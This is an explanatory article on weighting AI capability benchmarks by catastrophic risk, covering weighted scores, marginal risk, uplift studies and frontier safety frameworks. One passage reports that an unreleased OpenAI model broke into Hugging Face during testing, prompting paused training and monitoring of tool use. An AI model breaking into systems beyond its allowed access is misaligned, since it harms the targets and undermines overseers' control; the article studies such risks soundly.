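# Weighting AI Capability Tests by Catastrophic Risk

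## How the choice of tasks shapes a capability score

Weighting capability tests by catastrophic risk means making each task's share of an artificial intelligence (AI) system's overall score larger the more harm that success at the task could help cause. Capability tests, usually called benchmarks, are collections of graded tasks, such as answering exam questions, repairing faults in real software, or building a spreadsheet from a folder of documents. Developers publish benchmark results when they release a model, and outside testers combine results from many benchmarks into rankings. Tests of the same kind are also used to find out whether a model could help someone cause a disaster. Any overall score depends on which tasks count and how heavily, so a ranking that suits customers may be a poor guide to this risk.

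### From many scores to one

Most overall scores are weighted sums. Suppose a test has n tasks, that s₁, s₂, …, sₙ are a system's scores on them, and that w₁, w₂, …, wₙ are weights, none of them negative, which add up to 1. The overall score is then

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

A *task distribution* is a set of tasks with a weight for each. In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2014) writes a system's average performance as this same sum, with the probability of drawing each task as its weight. S is then the system's expected score when an examiner draws tasks at random with those probabilities. The probabilities may match how often each case occurs naturally, or an evaluator may deliberately raise them for the cases that matter more, as Burden (2024) notes in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*. Risk weighting is an example of the second approach.

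Two imaginary models are tested on three tasks: writing, mathematics and exploit development (writing code that uses a software flaw to break into a computer).

| | Writing | Mathematics | Exploit development | Overall, equal weights | Overall, weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Neither model changes between the last two columns, and yet the order flips. It does not take extreme weights to flip it. If writing and mathematics share the remainder evenly, B overtakes A as soon as exploit development counts for more than about 0.385 of the total, up from 0.333 under equal weights. So "more capable" has no definite meaning for this pair until somebody picks the weights. (The exception is a model that does at least as well as its rival on every task. It cannot fall behind, whatever the weights.)

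Burden distinguishes the share of mazes that a system solves from the size of the largest maze it can reliably solve. The share depends on which mazes are in the test, and two systems that both solve 99% may differ greatly in ability if the mazes were easy. The maximum size is a property of the system and should stay the same if the tester swaps easy mazes for hard ones. This supports the view that an evaluator's weighting cannot change a system's capability, but only for one ability at a time. Combining maze solving and translation into a single number still requires the evaluator to weight them.

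### Weights by simplicity

The best-known theoretical answer comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They started from an informal idea of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning the system under test.
- μ is an environment, a task in the broadest sense: the agent acts, and receives observations and numerical rewards in return.
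- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ. It plays the part of the task score.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight. Each extra bit of description halves it.

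Legg and Hutter could not have weighted all environments equally, because there are infinitely many of them and a total weight of 1 cannot be spread evenly over them. They gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They argued that an intelligent agent follows this principle, so a test should reward it on average.

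The weights fall very fast as complexity rises, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticizes this because an agent's score depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. Legg and Hutter themselves give the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which excels in one fairly complex environment, fails in the rest, and so gets a very low score. Scoring narrow systems this low is sensible in a measure of general intelligence, but it would be a serious defect in a measure of danger, because a system that could design pathogens and do nothing else would score about as badly as Deep Blue.

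The score also depends on the choice of reference computer. Kolmogorov complexity varies with the programming language, and a strange enough language can make almost any environment "simple". In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that with a suitable reference computer, any computable strategy, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They concluded that the measure, which Hutter had co-invented and published eight years earlier, is "entirely subjective". One of their constructions puts 0.999 of the weight on a single environment, where the agent's first action decides whether it gets full reward forever or none at all. An agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999 and one that starts with the wrong action scores below 0.001, regardless of what else either can do.

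In practice, nobody would pick such a machine. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a working test from random programs in a language of eight symbols, and discussed how other choices of reference machine would affect the test. A simple reference machine favours small abstract puzzles, rather like those in IQ tests. A very complicated one could imitate the real world, so that each challenge would count in proportion to how often it occurs there. The weights would then measure everyday relevance instead of simplicity.

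### Weights by economic or everyday relevance

Recent benchmarks of professional work mostly select tasks by economic value. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, covers the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within those sectors, it includes 44 mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. Professionals compared the models' work with that of human experts. Economic size affects only which occupations are included. The public set of 220 tasks has five for each occupation, so every occupation counts equally, however many people it employs.

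*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon et al., 2026) objects that equal weights on those 220 tasks would merely reflect how the tasks were sampled. It instead gives each sector its share of GDP and divides that share among the sector's occupations by employment. The paper's AI judge rated GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as matching or beating the human expert on 80% of the tasks for nurse practitioners, 60% for pharmacists and 20% for registered nurses. The plain average of the three is 53%, but the economic weights lower the health care figure to 28% because registered nurses far outnumber the other two groups. These numbers are rough, since each occupation has only five tasks, but the drop from 53% to 28% comes entirely from the weights.

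Some benchmarks weight or choose tasks by other measures of relevance. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for professional work, describes a benchmark that weights office tasks by how long they took a human or by their estimated price. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes separate indexes for law, health care, finance and other fields, and its *Capability Indexes Methodology* bases the weights on how often each capability appears in the field's real tasks. *JobBench* (2026) rejects economic value as the main guide and draws its 130 tasks from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated which of their duties they would want to hand over to a machine.

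### Counting everything equally

Most benchmark designers don't openly choose how to weight items. They average the item scores, which, as Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, treats every item as equally valuable. Hardly anyone defends this. Equal weighting is neutral only among the items on the list, and the score still depends on which items someone chose to include.

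In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) mapped tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents onto US occupations. The tasks were concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Management work is 88% digital but accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples, and legal work is 70% digital but accounts for 0.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to benchmark designers' preference for tasks that are easy to specify and check. A plain average over the available tasks therefore implicitly gives more weight to work that is easy to grade. Many tasks that bear on catastrophe are awkward to write down, grade or publish, so there is some reason to expect such an average to undercount them.

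The "no free lunch" theorems suggest that a complete list of tasks would not help to compare AI systems. They state that over all possible problems, under certain even-handed distributions, no method does better on average than any other. Hernández-Orallo warns against reading too much into this, since a problem and its opposite do not occur equally often in the real world. That is fair, but it also means that a comparison can distinguish between systems only because the distribution of problems is uneven.

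Giving equal weight to categories is a milder version of the default. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* assigns 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. Raschka's *aa intelligence index* lists Mistral Large 4's scores in these categories as 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7, and its overall score as 26.0. If knowledge work had 70% of the weight and the other categories had 10% each, the model would score about 35. If science had the 70% instead, it would score about 18.

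Weights also affect where developers put their effort, because developers work on what raises their scores. Haupt and colleagues model this as a game in which a benchmark designer announces weights and a laboratory decides where to spend. In the simplest case, the best weight to announce for a task is xw / (x + rs), where w is the task's social value, x is how readily spending improves performance on it, r is the laboratory's aversion to risk and s is the noise in the measurement. The announced weight is close to w only when spending readily improves performance or the measurement is precise. A danger score would have to be treated differently, since nobody wants laboratories to compete for high scores in exploit development.

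### Scores without a common unit

So far the weights have stood for importance, but they also have to account for the different scales on which tests are scored. Hernández-Orallo gives an obvious case: if one task's scores run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 10,000, the second largely determines the sum. The same can happen with models A and B if the exploit test reports the number of targets broken into out of ten, 2 for A and 6 for B, while the other tests still report fractions. The plain averages become 1.27 and 2.43, and B is ahead under nominally equal weights. Multiplying a score by ten has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying its weight by ten.

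Converting every score to a fraction puts the tests on one scale, but a tenth of the marks in writing and a tenth of the marks in exploit development are still not equal amounts of anything. Even within one test, going from 0.2 to 0.3 may be a far smaller improvement than going from 0.8 to 0.9. *Work Agents* cautions that scores from different benchmarks are not directly comparable, because they differ in unit and in strictness. The weights therefore also set how much a gain on one test counts relative to a gain on another. With weights of 0.1 for writing and 0.8 for exploit development, one point in exploit development counts as much as eight points in writing, and whoever chose the weights has accepted that ratio, knowingly or not.

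*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the computer scientist François Chollet, makes explicit how much each task counts toward a score. It assigns a value, ω, to each combination of a task and a level of skill. The value is never negative and never falls as skill rises, and for a test of human-like intelligence it is zero for tasks with no bearing on human life. Because ω depends on the level as well as the task, the first half of the marks on a task might be worth almost nothing and the last tenth a great deal. This is more realistic than a single weight per task, but no formula supplies ω, so the evaluator has more to decide and the score is only as good as those judgements. Statistical indexes such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which infers one number per model from its results on many benchmarks, get their unit from a modelling assumption instead.

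### Capability, propensity and risk

Even with good weights and well-scaled scores, the result would measure only *capability*, meaning what a system can do when its users set it up properly and it tries. Patwardhan and colleagues raised the win rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 by 5 percentage points using only a prompt that urged it to check its work, so a low score may be due to careless testing.

*Propensity* is what a system tends to do when it acts without such steering, for instance refusing a request or cheating on a task. Suppose the developer of model B trains it to refuse nine in ten exploit requests, and B still succeeds at 0.6 of those it accepts. A tester who counts refusals as failures will record 0.06, but B's capability is still 0.6, and anyone who finds a way around the refusals can use it. Burden, drawing on work by Harding and Sharadin, ties capability to success in cases where the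 model's output amounts to an attempt at the task, so refusals are not counted.

Risk also depends on who can reach the model, what they want, what else they need and how well their targets defend themselves. A common measure is *expected harm*, the sum over possible outcomes of probability times severity. If anyone can download model A but only a few vetted engineers can use model B, A may well lead to more harm, even though it scores 0.2 in exploit development and B scores 0.6. Some alarming skills may add little risk, because a person who had them would still lack money, materials or a way to carry out an attack.

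Nobody designed the existing weights to reflect catastrophic risk. Haupt and colleagues base theirs on what workers want from AI, and concede that these weights omit effects on safety. Weights based on GDP omit them too, since breaking into a hospital's network is a negligible part of any country's output. A *risk weight* would have to depend on how much expected catastrophic harm rises when AI performs a task better.

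## What it means to weight a task by its contribution to catastrophe

The case for risk weights rests on three premises:

1. Decisions about safety, such as whether to release a model and behind which safeguards, should turn on expected harm.
2. A measure of capability helps with these decisions only if it rises and falls with expected harm.
3. Tasks differ greatly in how much better performance on them adds to expected harm.

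If all three hold, a capability score meant for safety decisions should weight tasks differently, in line with what each one adds.

### Are the premises true?

Focusing on expected harm fits how risk scientists define risk. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) adopts Aven and Renn's definition of risk as "uncertainty about and severity of the consequences" of an activity for something people value. Developers apply the idea loosely. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, tracks a capability if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that the company should also estimate how probable and how large the harm would be.

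A principled alternative is to leave crisis scenarios unweighted, as *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) does, and look for preparations that would do well across many of them. This is sensible when nobody trusts the probabilities, which is usually the case for catastrophes. But a planner who does this still has to judge how severe each scenario is and what could cause it, and so would still care more about exploit development than about spreadsheets. Those judgments can support risk weights without trusted probabilities, though the weights will be coarser.

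A useful measure must track harm, but most existing tests ignore this. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 166 relied mainly or only on the share of cases that a model passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm. When they combined failure rates with estimates of how often the risky situation arises in real use, systems with similar scores could differ tenfold in implied risk. Most of these benchmarks test how models behave rather than what they can do, but capability scores can misrepresent risk in the same way.

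This premise alone doesn't establish the conclusion. If all skills improved together, a plain average would rise with the danger as reliably as a weighted one, and nobody would need risk weights. How closely skills do improve together is an empirical question.

Breaking into a power company's network plainly adds more to the danger than formatting slides does, and tasks within a single dangerous field also differ. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that information on how to create pathogens is already easy to find, and that would-be bioterrorists struggle with obtaining materials, growing cultures without killing them, and spreading the result. If they are right, a quiz on published virology should get little weight and a test of laboratory troubleshooting much more. Ordinary skills such as planning and debugging help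 with many kinds of attack, so tests of them may also deserve substantial weight.

### The weight as a rate of change

Let s₁, s₂, …, sₙ again be a system's scores on n tasks, and let H be the expected catastrophic harm over some stated period, given who can use the system and what protections exist. The risk weight of task i is

wᵢ = ∂H/∂sᵢ

This is the rate at which expected harm rises as performance on task i rises, while the other scores and the rest of the world stay as they are. If moving from 0.50 to 0.51 on a task adds two expected deaths a year, its weight is about 200 deaths a year per full point of score. An evaluator who wants an ordinary weighted average can divide each weight by their total. (The rate can also be negative, for skills that mostly help defenders.)

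Reliability engineers have used the same quantity since 1969, when Zygmunt Birnbaum proposed it as a measure of how much each part of a machine matters. Rausand shows in *Component Importance* that if the parts fail independently, Birnbaum's measure equals the probability that a part is *critical*, meaning that, given the state of the other parts, the machine works if and only if this one does. The same measure applies to an attack if we treat the attack as the machine and its steps as the parts. If a successful attack does damage D, the risk weight of a step is D times the probability that everything else is in place and the outcome depends only on this step. That probability may be tiny even for an alarming skill.

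### Skills that need each other and skills that replace each other

The weight of a task depends on the system's other skills. Suppose an attack needs two skills, and expected harm is proportional to the product of the scores on them. Economists call such skills complements. If either skill is enough by itself, the skills are substitutes, and the chance that at least one works is x + y − xy, where x and y are the scores.

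| Scores on the two skills | Average | Harm if the attack needs both | Harm if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The two systems have the same average. The balanced system is nearly three times as dangerous when the attack requires both skills, but the lopsided one is more dangerous when either skill is enough.

When two skills are complements, each skill's weight equals the score on the other. In the lopsided system, the strong skill has a weight of 0.1 and the weak one a weight of 0.9. Raising the weak skill from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the harm from 0.09 to 0.18, while raising the strong one from 0.9 to 1.0 increases it only to 0.10. In the balanced system, both weights are 0.5.

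No fixed weights can reproduce this ranking. Consider a third system that scores 0.1 and 0.9, so that its product is also 0.09. The balanced system's scores are exactly halfway between those of the two lopsided systems, so any fixed weighted sum will put its total halfway between theirs. The balanced system should rank above both, but a fixed weighted sum can never place it there.

For substitutes, the weight of a skill is one minus the score on the other, so the stronger skill gets 0.9 and the weaker one 0.1. Improving the weaker skill helps an attacker only when the stronger one fails, which happens one time in ten. Real attacks mix the two patterns. For example, an intruder might be able to get in through a software flaw or by deceiving an employee, but must then disable the backups. The weight of deception is then the chance of disabling the backups times the chance that the software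 flaw doesn't work. Models of whole attack chains use the same calculation with many more steps.

These rates describe small improvements, and a new model may bring a large one. If both scores rise from 0.1 to 0.9, the product rises from 0.01 to 0.81, but extrapolating from the weights at the starting point gives only 0.17. Rausand describes another measure, the improvement potential, which is the gain from making one part perfect. For the substitutes in the table, perfecting either skill raises the harm from 0.91 to 1, so the two skills have the same improvement potential, although their rates differ by a factor of nine. Estimating H before and after a big release is safer than multiplying old weights by new scores.

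The formulas also assume that the skills succeed or fail independently. A model that loses track of long tasks may fail at several steps for that one reason, and Rausand notes that Birnbaum's definition does not hold in such cases. Relevance alone is also not enough reason to multiply factors together. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that a product is zero if any factor is zero, and that this needs to be justified for each route to harm. For example, a system without direct access to any tools can still do damage through people who act on its answers.

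### What the model adds

Some of the harm in H would happen even if the model did not exist. *Marginal risk* is the part that the model adds to what people can already do with other tools. Kapoor and colleagues developed this idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) for models whose weights (the numbers inside the model) anyone can download. In their framework, an analyst identifies a threat, estimates the risk and defences that exist without such models, and looks for evidence of added risk. The analyst then assesses how easily society could defend against the added risk and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. The framework does not set exact criteria for the assessment, as *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) notes.

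Subtracting the harm that would happen anyway doesn't directly change the risk weights, because that harm doesn't depend on the model's scores and so drops out of the rate of change. Existing tools do affect the weights, because people use the best tool they have. If a free program already does a job at a level of 0.6, a new model that improves from 0.3 to 0.5 at that job adds nothing, so the task has zero weight for that model until the model passes 0.6.

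Users' own skills can reverse the ranking of two systems. For an attack that needs both skills, an expert might have the second at 0.8 but lack the first. This expert reaches 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with the lopsided system in the table, but only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 with the balanced one. The lopsided system is therefore more dangerous when this expert uses it, although the balanced one is more dangerous when a novice does, so the weights have to refer to particular kinds of user.

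*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the danger AI adds by experiment. One group of people attempts a safe stand-in for a harmful task with ordinary tools such as web search, another attempts it with AI, and the AI also attempts it alone. The main measure is the *uplift ratio*, the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it. This ratio is easy to compare across tasks, but it is not a risk weight. A rise in the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5% gives a ratio of 5, while a rise from 20% to 60% gives a ratio of only 3, although it adds a hundred times as much to the probability of harm. When nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a sign of a new kind of capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. This is useful as an alarm, but if the ratio were used as a weight, a rise from zero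 to one in a million would outrank any task with a finite ratio.

The choice of baseline can also hide a growing danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes tests that infer a new model's relative risk by comparing it with earlier models. This takes few resources and is often reasonable. But *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to justify each open release by comparison with the last, since nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. If twenty releases each add 5% to the existing risk, they will multiply it by about 2.7, even though each looked harmless compared with the one before. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year, avoids this problem.

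Some dangers have no pre-AI baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models and then adds their contribution, but notes that this method does not carry over directly to AI systems escaping human control. That risk does not exist without AI, so the marginal risk is the whole risk.

### Does the danger lie outside the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to any attempt to infer how dangerous a model is from its test results, because they think safety depends mostly on how and where people use the model. A phishing email, for example, is malicious because of the web page it links to, which the model has no access to. Any model that can write persuasive marketing can write such an email. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in email scanners.

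This is a good argument against a universal list of weights, but not against weights tied to a setting, since H already depends on who the users are and how well their targets defend themselves. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) takes the setting into account by treating a downloadable model as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of measured capability than a model that a company runs on its own servers. It does so because a well-resourced group can retrain a downloaded model to bring out more ability, and the developer can neither monitor that group nor refuse it service.

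Such weights go out of date. If software companies start to repair flaws within hours, the weight of exploit development falls even if no model changes. Kapoor and his co-authors say that an assessment should anticipate how defences will respond, and that AI may strengthen defences too. Narayanan and Kapoor reported that open models added little risk in automated flaw-finding, but they were judging the much weaker models of early 2024. Every set of weights needs a date and a list of assumptions about users and defences.

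Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse and allow a few exceptions. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of its use, so blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Similarly, a measurement of a model's skills is one input to an estimate of risk, but a bad estimate on its own.

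### One index or several thresholds

A second objection is that a single number conceals what decision-makers most need to know. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) offers a convenient example. It combines a model's safety score s, out of 100, with its capability c on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index:

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

A higher score means a safer model, and the user sets w anywhere from 0 (only the safety tests count) to 1 (only capability counts). With w at one half, a capable and well-behaved model with s = 90 and c = 60 scores 60, and so does a weaker and worse-behaved one with s = 60 and c = 40. The two get the same score even though the first probably needs protection against theft and the second needs better training. Because c is a general score, progress in office work lowers a model's safety rating just as an equal gain in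 science does.

AI developers mostly set separate thresholds for specific capabilities instead of combining capabilities in a weighted index. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with published policies and lists such thresholds among the common elements. Separate thresholds are clearly better than an index for choosing safeguards, because the right safeguard depends on which capability has grown. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, does nothing against computer intrusion.

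Separate thresholds can also miss danger, however. Suppose an attack needs two skills and the threshold for each is 0.6. A model that scores 0.55 on both stays under both thresholds, and the product of its scores is about 0.30. A model that scores 0.9 and 0.1 crosses one threshold, but its product is only 0.09. The thresholds therefore flag the less dangerous model and pass the more dangerous one. Fixing this requires a threshold for the whole attack as well as for its parts, which means someone has to work out how the parts combine. An index is also better than thresholds for some tasks, such as tracking a trend over several years or deciding which of many possible tests to build first. Anyone who publishes an index should publish the separate scores with it.

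### Which harms count

Definitions of "catastrophic harm" differ widely. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), Anthropic's 2023 policy defined it as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives the examples of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. An attack that killed 10,000 people would be a catastrophe under the first definition but would fall far short of the death toll in the second. The first definition also covers purely financial disasters, which gives hacking skills more weight.

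These definitions imply exchange rates between kinds of harm. If a thousand deaths and a loss of a hundred billion dollars were equally bad, one death would be as bad as losing $100 million. Comparing deaths with lost institutions is harder still, and a count of deaths would not include permanent human disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki list this outcome separately from extinction and the collapse of civilisation, because people might lose all real influence over the future while remaining alive and even prosperous.

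Suppose a gain in laboratory skill adds 100 expected deaths, and a gain in political persuasion adds a one in 10,000 chance that a country permanently loses free elections. The two gains deserve equal weight only if losing free elections is as bad as a million deaths. Someone who thinks it is as bad as ten million deaths will weight persuasion ten times as heavily as laboratory skill, while someone who counts only deaths will give persuasion no weight, and no experiment can settle which of them is right. Weighting by expected harm also means that a one in a thousand chance of a million deaths counts the same as a thousand certain deaths. People who especially fear the worst outcomes may reject that.

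A more basic dispute is whether to single out catastrophes at all. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field of AI safety should cover every harm from AI, including bias, loss of privacy and economic damage. One reason they give is that small and large harms often have the same cause. For example, language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because their training text contained both. Another is that a field concerned only with catastrophe will automatically neglect other work, even where that work would prevent more harm. They respond to the worry that catastrophes would then get too little attention by arguing that work on catastrophes would still come first if it deserved to, though they suspect that it would not.

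Their reply has some force against catastrophe-only weights. Expected harm already accounts for severity, so a very large disaster will dominate the sum if it is likely enough, and smaller harms need not be excluded in advance. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini are discussing how to organise a field of research, not how to design one instrument. Common harms show up after release in complaints, lawsuits and incident reports, and a developer can respond to them. A catastrophe may leave no chance to respond, which is a reason to measure its risk separately beforehand. Calling the result a "safety score" without saying which harms it omits would be misleading.

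### Which mistake is worse

Even people who agree on the harms will have to act on uncertain evidence. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this brings ethics into science. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid this judgment by reporting only probabilities and leaving the decision to others, because to report a probability is already to accept the hypothesis that the probability has that value.

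Philosophers call the chance of such mistakes *inductive risk*. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas showed that it also arises earlier, when scientists choose methods and record data. Her main case is a 1978 study of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Three groups of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers, in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and reached different results. Pathologists can make dioxins look safer or more dangerous than they are, depending on whether they call every borderline growth harmless or cancerous. The seven experts who read the slides in 1990, at the paper industry's request, could not agree on how to classify them and resorted to majority votes. Their reading led Maine to relax its rules.

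People who test AI systems must decide how to score a model that finds a software flaw and writes an attack that almost works. They may miss a danger if they record a failure, or raise a false alarm if they record a success. Vaccaro and colleagues consider a missed danger the more serious mistake in uplift studies. They recommend enough participants to give at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, such as a fivefold improvement. They also want researchers who report no effect to demonstrate that any effect is small, rather than merely fail to detect one.

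How far to lean in this direction depends on how much harm each error does. Let M be the harm from leaving a dangerous model unrestricted and F the harm from restricting a harmless one. Restriction has the lower expected harm whenever the probability of danger is above F / (F + M). If a missed danger is 9 times as harmful as a false alarm, the cut-off is 10%, and if it is 99 times as harmful, the cut-off is 1%. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that if governments postpone transparency rules until the evidence is in, they may never get the information that would supply it. But Douglas thinks it implausible to care about only one kind of error. F is not zero, because a needless restriction can keep a useful model from doctors or network defenders.

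Caution can also be added more than once without anyone noticing. If the graders, the experts who set the weights, and the officials who set the threshold each double the apparent danger to be safe, the final figure is eight times too high, though nobody chose that factor. It is better to make the grades and weights best estimates and put all the caution into the threshold, where other people can see and dispute it. Douglas's slides suggest that this separation will never be complete, because graders have to classify borderline cases one way or the other. They can, however, report the score twice, counting those cases first as failures and then as successes.

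## Which capabilities developers and regulators single out

AI companies already use crude risk weights. Their safety frameworks name a few domains in which the company will test its models and add safeguards if the models do too well. Progress in any other domain changes nothing under the policy, so unlisted tasks have a weight of zero. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, the company deems a model's risk acceptable for further development and release if the model reaches none of the listed capability levels.

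Listing a capability can commit a developer to expensive safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists cybersecurity and defines two levels for it, High and Critical. A model is at the Critical level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards in place even while it is developing such a model. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had preliminary evidence by August 2026 that an upcoming model, Astra, might be at this level. An unreleased OpenAI model had also broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. In response to both events, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, and began to monitor all of Astra's tool use. Monitoring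 adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. In September, OpenAI (2026) released Astra as its first model at the Critical level. The framework would not have required safeguards for an equally large jump in persuasion, because it does not list persuasion.

### Four lists

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and the company said in August 2026 that it would revise the document. Google DeepMind's current framework is from April 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is from July. The fourth list below comes from the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

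| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Two thresholds | Listed | Listed |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | No threshold | Listed | Listed |
| Cyberattack | Tracked | No threshold | Listed | Listed |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Threshold | Two levels | Part of loss of control |
| Misaligned or uncontrolled AI | Research only | Threshold | Lower "tracked" level | Listed |
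| Persuasion and manipulation | Dropped in 2025 | No threshold | Listed as exploratory | Listed |

Only chemical and biological weapons have a full entry in every column. OpenAI's "research" categories are an intermediate case because they have no thresholds of their own, but the company studies them and some affect the safeguards for a model that has crossed a threshold in another category.

OpenAI has the most explicit rules for admission. It tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

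1. There is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. The harm is new, in that nobody could bring it about at that scale or cost with the tools of, say, 2021.
5. People would feel the harm at once, or could not feasibly repair it.

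Severity alone isn't enough for a capability to be singled out. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to its research list in 2025 because much of the necessary expertise is classified, so the threat can't be fully studied outside classified settings. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. Those barriers justify a low risk weight, but the secrecy only makes the weight uncertain. Leaving out a domain because it is hard to test treats an unknown risk as zero.

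Google DeepMind lists the domains where its early research suggests serious risks are most likely to arise. It sets each main threshold at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable paths. Anthropic focuses on a narrower class of outcomes, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". This higher bar may be why its policy has no threshold for cyberattack, although its usage rules cover harms outside the policy. EU law defines systemic risk much more broadly, to include effects on public health, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Signatories of the Code must also look for risks beyond the four it lists.

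The weighting is partly a matter of degree. Google DeepMind recommends how well a developer should protect a model from theft at each threshold, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. It recommends level "2+" for weapons, cyberattack and manipulation, and level 3 or 4 for automated AI research, depending on how far the automation has gone. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its framework as addressing risks "in proportion to their severity", and these levels are about as close as any company comes to a published set of risk weights. However, they measure only the value of protecting a model from theft, and a capability could be very dangerous even if stealing the model would add little to the danger.

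### Domains first, models of harm second

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the non-profit SaferAI, examined how twelve companies arrive at their lists. Most scored near zero on commitments to search for previously unknown risks. Their frameworks tend to start from fixed categories, such as weapons and cyberattack, and lack a process for noticing new ones. The median score for risk identification was 16%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored 47%.

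The frameworks' wording fits this finding. OpenAI develops a threat model "for each Tracked Category", and Google DeepMind has developed scenarios for each domain it has identified. The companies therefore do the detailed modelling after they choose the domains, so it can refine a threshold but is unlikely to reveal that they chose the wrong domains.

The companies would reply that they do some modelling first. OpenAI's first criterion for listing a capability is that there is a causal path to harm. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain that Google DeepMind concentrates on risks where it can foresee how the necessary capabilities may arise, and leaves more speculative ones to later research. It also leaves out "structural" risks, which come from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems with no single one at fault,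 partly because a developer can do much less about them.

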